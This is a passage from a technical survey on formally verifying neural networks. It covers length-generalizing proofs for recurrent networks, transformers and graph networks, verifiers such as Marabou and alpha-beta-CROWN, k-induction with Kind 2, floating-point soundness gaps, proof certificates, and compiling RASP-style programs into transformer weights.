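3. The new digits add 2^k·(x_(k+1) + y_(k+1)) to the left side of the equation. Adding the same amount to the right side gives Z_k + 2^k·s_(k+1). By the definition of z, s_(k+1) equals z_(k+1) + 2·c_(k+1). The right side is therefore Z_k + 2^k·z_(k+1) + 2^(k+1)·c_(k+1), which is Z_(k+1) + 2^(k+1)·c_(k+1). This is the invariant for k + 1.
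4. After the last digits, the network receives one more pair of zeros. The sum s is then just the old carry, so the new carry is 0, and the invariant becomes X + Y = Z.

For 3 + 7, the network's units take these values:

| Step | x | y | Old carry | s | New carry | z |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 2 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 3 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |

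The last column, read from the bottom up, is 1010, or ten. Every number in the calculation is a multiple of one half and no larger than 3. Computers store such numbers exactly, so this proof also holds on real hardware. Lan and colleagues trained 84 configurations of conventional recurrent networks on the same task, and the best scored 79.4% on the test pairs.

### Where the search and the usual objectives fail

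Lan and colleagues prove similar theorems for four more languages. The theorem for balanced brackets covers only which symbols may come next, not how probable each one is. The network never predicts a closing bracket when none is open, and never predicts the end of the string while a bracket is open. But the probability it gives a new opening bracket, which should stay at 30%, falls to about 11% once ten brackets are open.

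For strings of n a's followed by n b's, n c's and n d's, the best network scored 99.9% but has not been proved correct. The search also failed on strings with two kinds of brackets, which require a stack to track which kind was opened last. The researchers doubled the population and used 20,000 training strings, but the resulting network still mishandled some strings. They had already built a correct 23-unit network by hand. Its description length was 147,804 bits, against 148,497 for the evolved network, so the correct network scored better on the objective but the search failed to find it.

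With the usual objectives, the preference can go the other way. *Bridging the Empirical-Theoretical Gap in Neural Network Formal Language Learning* (Lan, Chemla and Katzir, 2024) builds an LSTM by hand that is correct for n a's followed by n b's at every n, and compares it with LSTMs of the same size trained in 3,360 configurations. The best trained LSTM, whose training strings had n up to 21, was right up to n = 72 and wrong at 73, where its count had leaked slightly.

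An LSTM multiplies its memory at every step by a gate value between 0 and 1. To keep a count intact, the gate has to be practically 1, which takes a large weight. The hand-built network uses 127. Standard regularization penalizes large weights because it adds the sizes or the squares of the weights to the loss. Under both penalties, some networks close to the correct one had a lower loss but were less accurate. Without a penalty, the correct network and the best trained network had almost the same loss, at 0.358. Under description length, the correct network scored better than the networks near it, because 127 is short to write down. Its score was about 3,900, against 5,900 for the trained network.

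They examined only two-dimensional slices of weight space, for one language, so another correct LSTM could still be an optimum of the usual objectives. But their result is a reason to doubt that more data or longer training would have made the leaky counter exact.

### Graph algorithms with finitely many transitions

An LSTM's memory leaks because it can take intermediate values. In *Discrete Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, Rodionov and Prokhorenkova (2024) trained networks without such values on six graph problems, including breadth-first search and Dijkstra's shortest-path algorithm. The network updates all nodes at once, with the same weights at every step, and after each step it replaces the vector at every node and edge with one of a fixed, finite set of states. Hard attention gives each node a message from exactly one neighbour, so attention is not spread over more neighbours as the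 graph grows.

The states contain no edge weights or other numbers. The edge with the best number gets a flag, and this flag can affect which neighbour a node attends to but not the content of the message. A separate module copies, adds or increments the numbers, depending on the states.

A node's next state then depends only on its own state and one message, which depends only on the states of the neighbour that sent it and the edge between them. For breadth-first search, two node states and two edge states are enough. A node therefore has at most 2 × 2 × 2 = 8 cases on a graph of any size, and a tester can run the network on each and compare the result with the algorithm's. The tester can check edge states in the same way, and also confirms that the flag raises the attention score for every pair of states. Rodionov and Prokhorenkova conclude that nodes choose their neighbours by state and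 use the numbers only to break ties.

The researchers checked the transitions of their trained networks by hand and found them all correct. The networks had trained on graphs of at most 16 nodes and were right on every test graph, up to 1,600 nodes. On breadth-first search at that size, an earlier kind of network got 98.5% of the nodes right but no graph completely right.

The guarantee does not cover when to stop, because Rodionov and Prokhorenkova run the network for as many steps as the algorithm takes. It also depended on training with hints, which are the algorithm's correct intermediate states. Without hints, they tried only breadth-first search, and no network reached a perfect validation score. The best networks used their k states to number the layers of nodes around the starting point, and they made errors at distances greater than k.

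Mylonas and Spyropoulos (2026) applied the design to sorting in *From Shortcut Learning to Discrete Neural Insertion Sort*. They first examined a standard network trained on the steps of insertion sort and found that it took a shortcut. After 4 steps, its internal vectors already contained the sorted order for 32 of 64 inputs, while insertion sort needed at least 14 steps for each. So its outputs could be right without its steps matching those of insertion sort. Their own network holds six discrete states and receives the result of every comparison. After training on sequences of 16 numbers, it sorted all test sequences of 64 and 128 numbers.

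This evidence consists of tests, and checking finitely many transitions would not prove that the network sorts correctly at every length. To decide when an insertion is finished, the network takes a softmax average over all the links between neighbouring numbers. Longer sequences have more of these links, so the decision may depend on length. The network also needed direct training on this decision, and without it failed to sort any sequence, even at length 16.

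### Proofs for an extracted controller

*Differentiable Exact Learning* (Papazov, D'Angelo and Flammarion, 2026) trains a network by gradient descent on data that include no internal states. The network moves around an unlimited grid of symbols. At each step it reads the symbol in its current cell, writes a symbol, and then moves or stops. The training data record these steps for a correct program. The network's memory is a vector h, and reading the symbol x changes it to A_x·h, where A_x is a trained matrix. Other matrices turn h into scores, and the network takes the action with the highest score.

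After training on 250 traces of decimal sums with at most three digits, successful networks added two 5,000-digit numbers made up entirely of nines, getting all 50,070,010 steps right. Even so, the training data do not determine the algorithm. For binary addition, the researchers constructed a 14-state controller that reproduces every correct trace for numbers of up to three digits but stops too early on longer ones, whereas the correct controller has 11 states. They also prove, by reduction from the halting problem, that no algorithm can compute a sufficient test length for machines of this kind.

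They therefore extract a finite controller from the network. They run the network on random inputs, collect the vectors h, and treat vectors close together as one state. Then they merge states as long as the transitions stay consistent. If a conflict arises, they halve the distance that counts as close and start again. In a second version of the network, every column of the matrices is a probability distribution, and they only need to take the most probable entry in each.

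Eight proofs show that the extracted controllers are correct on inputs of every length. The proofs cover binary and decimal addition and multiplication, and a controller that can simulate any Turing machine with a binary alphabet. GPT-6 Astra wrote the proofs and the researchers verified them. A program checks the finitely many transitions, and induction extends the result to runs of any length.

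Extending these theorems from the controllers to the networks requires a proof that h stays near the values that stand for states. In the second version, let e be the vector with a 1 for the controller's current state and 0 elsewhere. Suppose that the entries of h and e differ by at most ε in total at every step of every valid run, and that rounding changes a score by at most ρ. Then the network always acts like the controller if the right action's score exceeds every other score by more than ε + 2ρ.

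But "at every step of every valid run" is itself a claim about all lengths, and the evidence for it is experimental. Small errors could add up. If one ten-millionth of the weight in h strayed at each step and never came back, only about 37% would be in the right place after ten million steps. Extra training pushed the stray probabilities down to the smallest positive numbers the computer can store, but not to zero. Anyone who needs the guarantee today can run the extracted controller in place of the network.

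### A certified block beside a language model

*Attention at Absolute Zero* (Mohsenvand, 2026) proves results about the trained network itself, which was trained using only yes-or-no answers. The task is to read statements such as "Maria Lopez is the mother of Tom Baker" and decide whether one person is an ancestor of another. A frozen language model with 7 billion parameters reads each sentence, and a small trained block combines the facts. The block keeps three bits for every pair of mentions and updates them in loops, each time checking for a third mention that links the two. It can switch bits on but never off, and it can answer yes only if a bit is on.

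Two finite checks are enough to determine whether such a block is correct for every number of statements. The first rules out a false yes. In any context where the right answer is no, the people split into the descendants of the first person in the question and everyone else, including the second person. Mohsenvand maps every such context onto one small template with the same two groups. By induction on the loops, any bit that is on for a pair in the full context is also on for the matching pair in the template. So a block that answers no on the template answers no on all of these contexts.

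The second check rules out a missed yes. Extra statements can only switch on more bits, so a chain of ancestors that leads to yes on its own also does so inside a larger context. It remains to show that the block can handle a chain of any length. If joining two shorter chains always restores a suitable set of bits, a chain of L statements leads to yes within

> t₀ + log₂ L (rounded up) + 1

loops, where t₀ is a constant for the block. A chain of 1,000 statements adds ten loops to the constant part.

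All 23 blocks that had learned the task passed the checks, and the proof assistant Lean has also checked the proof for nine of them. The five blocks that had not learned the task failed the checks. One of those five needed two loops for every statement in a chain, and it failed on chains of four when run for only the number of loops it is allowed. It was right on 3,000 random contexts when a test let it run until its bits stopped changing.

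The proofs assume that nobody is their own ancestor, that every statement and question names two different people, and that the block's input bits are correct. The last assumption depends on the language model, which read 24,190 of 24,192 test sentences correctly.

### Where the knowledge of the algorithm comes from

Each of these proofs reduces an infinite set of inputs to a small set of cases and an induction. This works even for the counter for a's and b's, which can take infinitely many values, because the output depends only on whether the counter is zero or positive. The proofs differ in how much the researchers had to supply.

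| Work | What the network learned from | What the guarantee assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Cai and colleagues | every subprogram call | scratch pad, pointers and stack; a complete list of cases |
| Lan and colleagues | example strings and sums | exact arithmetic, for the counters |
| Rodionov and Prokhorenkova | every intermediate state | correct handling of numbers; the right number of steps |
| Papazov and colleagues | every visible action | the grid; for the network itself, a limit on drift |
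| Mohsenvand | yes-or-no answers | correct reading of the sentences; no cycles |

Methods that used weaker supervision usually relied on a more restrictive design or a larger search. Mohsenvand's block learned from answers alone, but its design only lets it link pairs through a third item and add facts. Lan and colleagues assumed little about the algorithm and needed a huge search, which still did not find a stack. When researchers removed supervision without changing the design, training tended not to produce the exact solution, as with breadth-first search and insertion sort. Mohsenvand also cites a recurrent adder proved correct at every length in Lean. Its training included the correct carry after every step, and a variant that received it only after the last step has no proof.

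Each proof applies to a particular set of weights, so another training run needs a new check, and none of the proofs guarantees that training will succeed. The certified parts are also tiny by current standards. The networks that Lan and colleagues evolved have about ten units, and the smallest of Papazov and colleagues' networks for simulating Turing machines has 4,335 parameters. The 7-billion-parameter model alongside Mohsenvand's block was tested but not proved correct.

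## Automatic verification tools

In most of the proofs so far, people worked out the cases or the invariant by hand, whereas automatic verifiers search for the proof. The best-developed verifiers handle networks with a fixed number of inputs. A user supplies the network, a region of inputs and a description of a bad output. The verifier then tries either to find an input in the region that gives a bad output or to prove that none exists.

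### Case splitting and bound propagation

Most of these networks use the function ReLU(z) = max(z, 0), which replaces negative numbers by zero. Desmartin, Isac and colleagues, in *A Certified Proof Checker for Deep Neural Network Verification in Imandra*, use a small example with two inputs, x₁ and x₂, each between 0 and 1:

> y = 2·ReLU(x₂ − x₁) − ReLU(2x₁ + x₂)

Suppose we want to prove that y stays below 1.5. A crude method is to track the range of each quantity separately. The first ReLU outputs a number between 0 and 1 and the second a number between 0 and 3, so y is at most 2·1 − 0 = 2. This bound is too weak because the method treats the two ReLUs as independent. The first outputs 1 only when x₁ = 0 and x₂ = 1, and the second then also outputs 1, rather than the 0 used in the bound.

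Case splitting avoids this. A ReLU either passes its input on unchanged or outputs zero, and in both cases the network becomes a linear formula. Since 2x₁ + x₂ is never negative, only the other ReLU needs splitting:

- If x₂ ≥ x₁, then y = 2(x₂ − x₁) − (2x₁ + x₂) = x₂ − 4x₁, which is at most 1.
- If x₂ ≤ x₁, then y = −(2x₁ + x₂), which is at most 0.

The Reluplex algorithm and the verifier Marabou start with only the linear constraints, without requiring that each ReLU output the correct value for its input. If a standard linear solver finds no solution, no counterexample exists. If it finds a solution that also satisfies the ReLU requirement, that solution is a counterexample. Otherwise, the verifier splits the problem into two cases and tries again on each.

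A verifier may have to check 2ⁿ cases for a network with n ReLUs. Zhou, Chavez and colleagues note in *Clip-and-Verify* that the problem is NP-complete, so no known method is fast on every network. One standard test set shows where the difficulty comes from by turning logical formulas into networks with a single hidden layer. Some input to the network produces a bad output exactly when some assignment of true and false to the formula's variables satisfies the formula.

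The CROWN family of verifiers delays the splitting by enclosing each ReLU between straight lines. For z between −1 and 1, ReLU(z) is never above (z + 1)/2. Putting this line in place of the first ReLU gives

> y ≤ (x₂ − x₁ + 1) − (2x₁ + x₂) = 1 − 3x₁ ≤ 1

which proves the claim without any splitting. The bound is exact here, but in larger networks the slack usually builds up from layer to layer. Rosen (2026), in *(DNN)²*, finds the bounds from existing linear and semidefinite relaxations overly conservative. The leading verifier, α,β-CROWN, therefore adjusts the slopes of the lines to tighten the bound, and if that isn't enough, it splits a case and recomputes the bounds for each half. The choice of what to split matters too. Davis (2026) sped up both Marabou and α,β-CROWN by looking ahead before each choice.

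### What the verifiers can handle

Researchers compare verifiers every year in a competition called VNN-COMP. The 2026 edition had 3,618 problems on 553 networks, as Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026), in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*, report. α,β-CROWN came first among 13 tools. Second place went to Vibecheck, which two researchers created in two months with the coding agent Claude Code. The problems vary widely:

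| Test set | Networks | Parameters | Property | Problems |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu | collision avoidance for aircraft | 13,000 | suitable turn advice in given situations | 186 |
| VGGNet16 | image classifier | 138 million | same label after small pixel changes | 18 |
| ViT | two vision transformers | 68,000–76,000 | same label after small pixel changes | 200 |
| safeNLP | classifiers of sentence vectors | 4,000 | same class throughout a box of vectors | 1,080 |
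| cersyve | safety certificates for controllers | 1,000–4,000 | safe states lead only to safe states | 12 |

Some of the problems for the network with 138 million parameters are easier than its size suggests, because they allow only a single pixel to change. A small network can be harder to verify if the region of inputs is large. Memory is another limit. Duong's *Compositional Neural Network Verification via Assume-Guarantee Reasoning* breaks a large verification task into smaller ones. In tests on seven networks, this method verified nearly seven times as many problems as existing verifiers.

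Kaulen, Ladner and colleagues (2025) report in *The 6th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2025)* that α,β-CROWN produced 1,493 proofs and 1,082 counterexamples in the main track. They also observe that the best tools have converged on bound propagation with case splitting, run on graphics processors.

Transformers are harder to verify because attention multiplies queries by keys and then applies softmax, and neither operation is piecewise linear. The two vision transformers in the table have two and three layers, with three attention heads each. Their designers deliberately made them shallow and narrow and replaced the usual normalization with a kind that is easier to verify. The networks classify about 60% of ordinary test images correctly. The property to verify is that the label stays the same when every pixel value changes by at most 1/255.

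The safeNLP problems concern language, but a language model first turns each sentence into a vector, which the classifier receives as 30 numbers regardless of the sentence's length. The verifier examines only the classifier, so the proof does not cover the language model.

### One theorem per length

Bollig defines a feed-forward network as a sequence of layers whose weight matrices have fixed dimensions, so each network takes a fixed number of inputs. To verify a transformer on strings of 50 letters, one has to write out the computation at all 50 positions as a single large network. The resulting proof covers only length 50. Length 51 needs its own proof because it gives a different network, with more ReLUs and more attention scores. Even verifying every length up to 51 would not distinguish PARITY from PARITY_50.

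Recurrent networks have the same problem if the verifier unrolls them, which means copying the network once for each letter. Take a network with a single number h as its state, which starts at 0 and changes by

> h′ = ReLU(h/2 + x)

where x is between 0 and 1. Unrolling shows that h is at most 1 after one step, 1.5 after two and 1.75 after three. However long this continues, it gives only a list of separate bounds.

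An invariant covers all lengths with one check. If h is at most 2 before a step, it is at most 2/2 + 1 = 2 after the step. Since h starts at 0, it never exceeds 2. An ordinary verifier can do this check because one step of the network has a fixed number of inputs. But the invariant has to be right. The guess "h is at most 1.5" holds for the first two steps but fails the check, because 1.5/2 + 1 is 1.75.

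The cersyve problems in the competition already have this form. In each, the verifier checks whether a controller, started anywhere in a certified set of states, always moves to another state in the set. A single proof covers any number of steps, as long as the model of the controlled system is accurate. But the problems have only two to six state variables, and each requires training a certificate to define the set.

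*Verifying Recurrent Neural Networks Using Invariant Inference* (Jacoby, Barrett and Katz, 2020) presents a tool that automates the search for invariants of recurrent networks. The tool generates candidate bounds, which may grow with the number of steps, on the network's memory. It uses a feed-forward verifier to test whether one step preserves these bounds, and adjusts them if it does not. It then checks whether the bounds imply the desired property. This was orders of magnitude faster than unrolling the network. However, the experiments concerned robustness, for which rough bounds on the state can be enough. For PARITY, bounds on each memory unit may be too crude to separate the "even" states from the "odd" ones.

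### Extracting an automaton

In *Extracting automata from recurrent neural networks using queries and counterexamples*, Weiss, Goldberg and Yahav (2024) look for a finite automaton that behaves like the whole network. They use a classical learning algorithm that builds an automaton from queries about whether particular strings belong to the language, and they answer each query by running the network. Once the algorithm produces a candidate automaton, they compare it with a coarse version of the network that treats many nearby state vectors as one state.

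When the map and the automaton give different results for a string, the method checks the network's output to see which is wrong. If the automaton is wrong, the method returns the string to the learning algorithm as a counterexample. If the map is wrong, it has merged states that behave differently, so the method divides the region containing them more finely. The search ends when it finds no more disagreements or runs out of time.

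This is a good way to find errors. The comparison turned up strings that some of the networks got wrong despite perfect scores on their test data. It does not prove the network equivalent to the final automaton, because the map records only states the search has visited and may still merge states that behave differently on some longer string. A verifier could close this gap by proving, as an inductive invariant, that every vector in each region moves to the correct next region.

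### Balanced brackets in Lustre

For C-RASP programs, Jiang and colleagues write the step-by-step equations in Lustre, a language for embedded systems in which every variable is an endless stream of values. Kind 2, an existing model checker for Lustre, can then search for the proof.

Their main example recognizes balanced brackets, such as "[[][]]". A string is balanced if no prefix has more closing than opening brackets and the totals are equal. In C-RASP:

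```
Open(i)  := #[j ≤ i] Q_[(j)
Close(i) := #[j ≤ i] Q_](j)
Below(i) := Open(i) < Close(i)
Bad(i)   := #[j ≤ i] Below(j)
OK(i)    := Bad(i) = 0 and Open(i) = Close(i)
```

In Lustre, "pre" gives a variable's previous value, and an arrow supplies the value to use at the first position, where there is no previous one. With 0 for an opening bracket and 1 for a closing one, the program becomes:

```
open  = (0 -> pre open)  + (if letter = 0 then 1 else 0)
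close = (0 -> pre close) + (if letter = 1 then 1 else 0)
below = open < close
bad   = (0 -> pre bad)   + (if below then 1 else 0)
ok    = (bad = 0) and (open = close)
```

On the string "[]][" it runs as follows:

| Letter | open | close | below | bad | ok |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| [ | 1 | 0 | false | 0 | false |
| ] | 1 | 1 | false | 0 | true |
| ] | 1 | 2 | true | 1 | false |
| [ | 2 | 2 | false | 1 | false |

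The totals are equal at the end, but the count "bad" still includes the violation at the third letter, so the program rejects the string.

Lustre streams are infinite, so Jiang and colleagues represent a string by adding an end marker and then repeating a filler symbol forever. To compare two C-RASP programs, they run both Lustre translations on the same stream and use Kind 2 to try to prove that the answers agree whenever a valid string ends. If the answers can differ, Kind 2 may find a stream on which they do, and that stream can be translated back into an ordinary string. The Lustre translation stays reasonably small, except that counting over a window of recent positions requires a delayed copy of the variable for each position in the window.

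### k-induction

Model checkers such as Kind 2 prove properties of endless streams by k-induction. For a property P and a whole number k, a solver for logic and arithmetic has to establish two facts:

- P holds at the first k steps.
- Whenever P holds at k steps in a row, it also holds at the next one.

For k = 1 this is ordinary induction. A larger k can help because the second fact then assumes that P holds in more consecutive states. Suppose two variables start at 0 and 1 and swap values at every step, and P states that the first variable is 0 or 1. Ordinary induction fails because the state (0, 7) satisfies P but leads to (7, 0), which doesn't. The program never reaches (0, 7), but the induction step doesn't rule it out. With k = 2 the proof succeeds, since two consecutive states can both satisfy P only if both values are 0 or 1.

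Sometimes no k is large enough. Consider a second bracket program that tracks the current nesting depth and a flag:

```
depth = (0 -> pre depth) + (if letter = 0 then 1 else -1)
alive = (true -> pre alive) and (depth >= 0)
ok2   = alive and (depth = 0)
```

Let P be the claim that ok and ok2 always agree. The solver has to consider a state in which open − close is 2, depth is 7, and neither program has recorded a violation. Both answers are "false", so P holds. It still holds after one closing bracket, but after two, ok is true and ok2 is false. Starting from larger numbers can delay the disagreement by any number of steps, so the second fact is false for every k.

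The proof needs a stronger invariant:

> depth = open − close, and alive is true exactly when bad = 0

Both parts of the invariant hold at the start. An opening bracket adds 1 to both sides of the equation, and a closing bracket subtracts 1 from both. The depth is negative exactly when open is less than close, so the flag turns false at the same letter at which "bad" first rises above zero. The invariant therefore holds after every step, which implies that ok and ok2 agree on strings of every length.

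Kind 2 also searches for such auxiliary invariants, but because equivalence of C-RASP programs is undecidable, it can't always succeed and may run until someone stops it.

### Solved cases and timeouts

Jiang and colleagues built Kind 2 into a search for C-RASP programs. The search makes small random changes to a program and tends to keep those that reduce its errors on labelled strings or make it simpler. They used it for two tasks on 18 languages, with a limit of 300 seconds. In minimization, the search starts from a specification program and looks for a simpler program that accepts the same strings. In constraint learning, it looks for a program that fits a set of examples and accepts only strings that a given specification allows. Kind 2 checks each candidate, and every counterexample it finds becomes a new example for the search.

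Minimization succeeded on 15 of the 18 languages and constraint learning on 11. Some of the results, in seconds:

| Language | Minimization: search | Minimization: proof | Constraint learning: search | Constraint learning: proof |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAJORITY | 4.8 | 19.9 | 61.4 | 8.9 |
| Balanced brackets | 27.7 | 41.7 | timeout | timeout |
| Brackets at most 2 deep | 63.9 | 90.8 | 68.5 | 48.2 |
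| Brackets at most 12 deep | timeout | timeout | timeout | timeout |
| n a's, then n b's, then n c's | 88.7 | 42.4 | timeout | timeout |
| Up to four alternating blocks of a's and b's | 79.1 | 59.8 | 279.4 | 18.3 |

For balanced brackets, minimization took 21 rounds of searching and checking. A timeout means the loop found no fully correct program in time, but doesn't show whether the search or the proof was the obstacle. In the successful runs, the proofs took between 6 and 91 seconds in total. This is practical for theorems about strings of every length, though the programs have only a few lines.

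The search also ran without Kind 2, on examples alone. For brackets at most 2 deep, the resulting program was right on all 200 held-out strings but wrong on about two of the 800 strings it had learned from. Testing on the held-out strings alone would not have revealed that the program was incorrect.

A proof that a program is equivalent to its specification does not show that the specification is correct. Jiang and colleagues describe their version of MAJORITY as the strings with at least as many a's as b's, but the program they print for it accepts strings with at most as many a's as b's. This may be just a slip in the listing. If that program were used as the specification, Kind 2 could correctly prove other programs equivalent to it, even though they would all recognize the wrong language.

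The larger gap is that this loop never uses a trained transformer. Kind 2 verifies a program that the search synthesized from examples or from another program. Jiang and colleagues also trained transformers on many of the same languages. For brackets at most 2 deep, their program is proved correct at every length, while their transformer scored 82.5% at lengths up to 50 and 66.8% at lengths 101 to 150. Huang and colleagues got transformers to generalize on languages of this kind, so the low scores may come from the training settings. But the program's proof would not cover even a transformer with perfect scores. That would require proving that the transformer and the program agree on every string, and the synthesis method provides no way to produce such a proof. Extracting the program from the transformer's weights is more direct, but the extraction must also be proved correct.

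### Real numbers and the numbers in the machine

Many verifiers model a network's arithmetic with real numbers, but the network runs on rounded ones. A 32-bit floating-point counter that goes up by 1 stops at 16,777,216, because adding 1 to that number rounds back to it. Starting from there, adding 1 and then subtracting 16,777,216 gives 0, but subtracting first gives 1. A proof over the real numbers covers only the answer 1, while the machine's answer depends on the order of operations, which can differ between processors.

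In *No Soundness in the Real World*, Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity (2025) built networks that detect the precision or the order of operations on the machine they run on and change their behaviour accordingly. All the verifiers they tested were vulnerable. Even a verifier that accounts for rounding in its own calculations may bound only the ideal real-number output, which can differ from what the deployed network produces. The networks in the paper were malicious by design, and an ordinary network whose outputs stay well away from the decision threshold is much less exposed.

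Milder forms of the problem occur in ordinary use. In 2025, the competition's organizers found counterexamples that violated a property on one machine but not on another. They scored the results both exactly and with a tolerance of one millionth. With the tolerance, wrong or unsupported answers rose from 2 to 20 for the verifier CORA and from 5 to 17 for NeuralSAT. α,β-CROWN had none under either scoring. The 2026 rules specify one reference program for running the networks, but Ladner and colleagues acknowledge that borderline cases still depend on the implementation.

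The code that does the arithmetic can also contain bugs. Sutter (2026), in *A Team of Researchers from Columbia and CertiK Introduce TensorLean*, reports on a tool for verifying GPU kernels, the small programs that do a network's calculations on a graphics processor. The tool proved 83 of 149 kernel instances correct and found 38 bugs.

When the number of inputs is fixed, a safety margin can often allow for rounding. This is harder for a certificate that covers all lengths, because the standard bound on the rounding error of a sum grows with the number of terms. A margin that is ample at 100 letters may be too small at 100,000. Kind 2 counts with exact whole numbers of any size, so its theorem about MAJORITY doesn't carry over to the device that rounds to ten binary places.

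### Checking the verifier's proof

Verifiers are large programs and have bugs. The competition now includes problems with deliberately hidden counterexamples, so a verifier that reports a proof for one of them must have a bug. Proving a whole verifier correct would be nearly infeasible, so researchers have the verifier output its proof as a certificate that a much simpler program can check.

Marabou's certificate is the tree of case splits, with a short argument at the end of each branch. The argument shows that the linear constraints there contradict each other, and it rests on a classical result called the Farkas lemma. Take the small network from the beginning of this section and suppose that y could be 1.5 or more. In the branch with x₂ ≥ x₁, adding suitable multiples of the network's equations gives

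> y − x₂ + 4x₁ = 0

But y is at least 1.5, x₂ is at most 1 and x₁ is at least 0, so the left side is at least 0.5. In the other branch, the equations give y + 2x₁ + x₂ = 0, and the left side is at least 1.5. The verifier may need a long search to find the right multiples, but a checker only has to do the arithmetic.

An earlier checker for these certificates was an ordinary C++ program with no guarantee that it was correct. Desmartin and colleagues wrote a new one in Imandra, a programming language and proof assistant. The new checker uses exact arithmetic, and they formally proved that whenever it accepts a certificate, the constraints have no solution. On average it took between 4.5 and 5 times as long as the original verification and checking. It handles ReLU networks and could be extended to other piecewise linear networks, a class that excludes networks with softmax attention.

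With such a checker, users don't have to trust Marabou's search, but they still have to trust Imandra and the translation of the network into constraints. The theorem is also still about real numbers. Kaulen and colleagues describe making proofs mandatory as a long-term goal for the competition.

An inductive invariant can be a certificate in the same way. For the two bracket programs, a checker needs only the line "depth = open − close, and alive is true exactly when bad = 0". It can confirm that the invariant holds at the start, that reading either of the two letters preserves it, and that the conclusion follows from it. These checks cover strings of every length, and they don't require repeating the search that found the invariant.

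## Programs compiled into network weights

A model checker such as Kind 2 can prove a C-RASP program correct, but the proof does not cover any transformer. A compiler can calculate, without any training, weights that make a transformer carry out the program. If the compiler is correct, the proof also applies to the compiled transformer.

### A RASP program inside Tracr

Lindner, Kramár and colleagues (2023), in *Tracr*, built a compiler for RASP. One of their example programs calculates, at every position, what fraction of the letters so far are x's:

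```
is_x       = (tokens == "x")
prevs      = select(indices, indices, <=)
frac_prevs = aggregate(prevs, is_x)
```

Here "tokens" holds the letters and "indices" holds the position numbers. Tracr first works out every value that each variable can take, so it needs a list of allowed letters and a maximum length. It then gives each variable its own coordinates in the vector that the transformer holds at every position. A variable such as the letter gets one coordinate for each possible value, with a 1 for the current value and 0 for the others. A numerical variable gets a single coordinate. The compiled example has 14 coordinates: 12 for the inputs, one for is_x and one for frac_prevs.

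The first line of the program treats each position separately, so it becomes a feed-forward layer, which reads the coordinate for the letter x and writes 0 or 1 to the coordinate for is_x. The *select* line becomes the query and key matrices of an attention head. They give a score of 100 to every position that passes the test and 0 to the rest, so softmax divides nearly all the weight equally among the selected positions. A start symbol gets a score of 50, which matters only when the program selects nothing. The *aggregate* line becomes the matrices that average is_x over the selected positions and write the result to frac_prevs. On the string "xacx", the network computes:

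| Position | Letter | is_x | Selected positions | frac_prevs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | x | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | a | 0 | 0, 1 | 1/2 |
| 2 | c | 0 | 0, 1, 2 | 1/3 |
| 3 | x | 1 | 0, 1, 2, 3 | 1/2 |

The compiled network can't handle strings beyond its maximum length, because each position number has its own coordinate and a longer string would need coordinates the network doesn't have. The limit doesn't come from attention thinning out over longer strings, since with a score gap of 100, a single selected position keeps more than half the attention weight up to about 10^43 letters.

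Tracr also assumes a simpler architecture than current language models use. It omits normalization layers, and *A CPU Inside an LLM* (2026) lists other assumptions that don't hold for newer designs, such as absolute position numbers and constant offsets in the feed-forward layers.

### Compiling for every length

Yang and Chiang's C-RASP compiler avoids a maximum input length by not using a separate coordinate for each possible position or count. It stores each count as a single fraction, as in the MAJORITY example. It also stores the negative of each number alongside it, so the entries of every vector add up to zero. Normalization subtracts a vector's average and then rescales the vector. Since the average here is already zero, normalization only rescales the vector, which doesn't change which of two counts is larger.

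The network needs at most one block of layers for each level of nesting among the counts, so one block is enough for MAJORITY and two are enough for balanced brackets. Yang and Chiang prove by induction on the nesting that the network matches the program on every string. The compiled MAJORITY network is therefore proved correct on inputs of every length, assuming exact arithmetic.

C-RASP has no loops. Shaw, Cohan and colleagues (2024), in *ALTA*, present a language that does, and their compiler implements a loop by applying the same layer again and again until a halting condition holds. In their parity program, every position starts with its own bit and a flag that records whether it is done. At first only the leftmost position is done. In each pass, a position that is not done checks its left neighbour. If the neighbour is done, the position flips its own bit when the neighbour's bit is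 1, and is then done as well. For the input 101:

| Passes | Bits | Done |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1, 0, 1 | yes, no, no |
| 1 | 1, 1, 1 | yes, yes, no |
| 2 | 1, 1, 0 | yes, yes, yes |

The last bit is 0, so the number of ones is even. Induction on the number of passes proves the program correct at every length. The invariant is that after t passes, the first t + 1 positions are done and each holds the parity of the bits up to and including its own, while the other positions still hold their original bits. A string of N bits therefore takes N − 1 passes.

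One version of the program finds the left neighbour by its position number, so its compiled network has a maximum input length. Another uses relative position ("one place to the left"), so the same finite set of weights can be used at every length. But the compiled network only approximates the program, because it uses softmax with large but finite scores in place of exact selection. A certificate for the weights would also have to bound that error at every length. In tests, the compiled parity networks made no errors on strings of 21 to 40 bits, and a compiled adder correctly added every sampled pair of numbers with up to 50 digits.

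ALTA also produces smaller networks. Tracr's feed-forward layers can need an entry for every combination of values, whereas ALTA's use rules that include only the relevant variables. A program that translates commands such as "jump twice" into actions has more than 10^60 possible combinations of values, but its feed-forward layers need fewer than 2,000 units. Even so, *The New Compiler Stack* (2026), a survey, describes program size and the range of operations as significant limits on this kind of compilation.

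### Parity in two layers

Chiang and Cholak (2022), in *Overcoming a Theoretical Limitation of Self-Attention*, built a parity network by hand that needs only two layers, whatever the length. It accepts bit strings with an odd number of ones. Let k be the number of ones and n the number of positions, including a start symbol at position 0. The network works as follows:

1. An attention head gives every position equal weight, which yields k/n.
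2. The position vectors contain i/n, and a feed-forward layer uses them to compute (max(0, k − i − 1) − 2·max(0, k − i) + max(0, k − i + 1)) / n at each position i. This is 1/n at position k and zero everywhere else.
3. Two more heads average these numbers, one with extra weight on odd positions and the other with extra weight on even positions. The difference s between the two averages is positive if k is odd and negative if k is even.

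The network converts s into a probability, 1/(1 + e^(−s)), and accepts if it is above one half. The sign of s is correct at every length, so in exact arithmetic the network never makes a mistake. But s gets very small. For even n,

> s = ± 2·tanh(c) / n²

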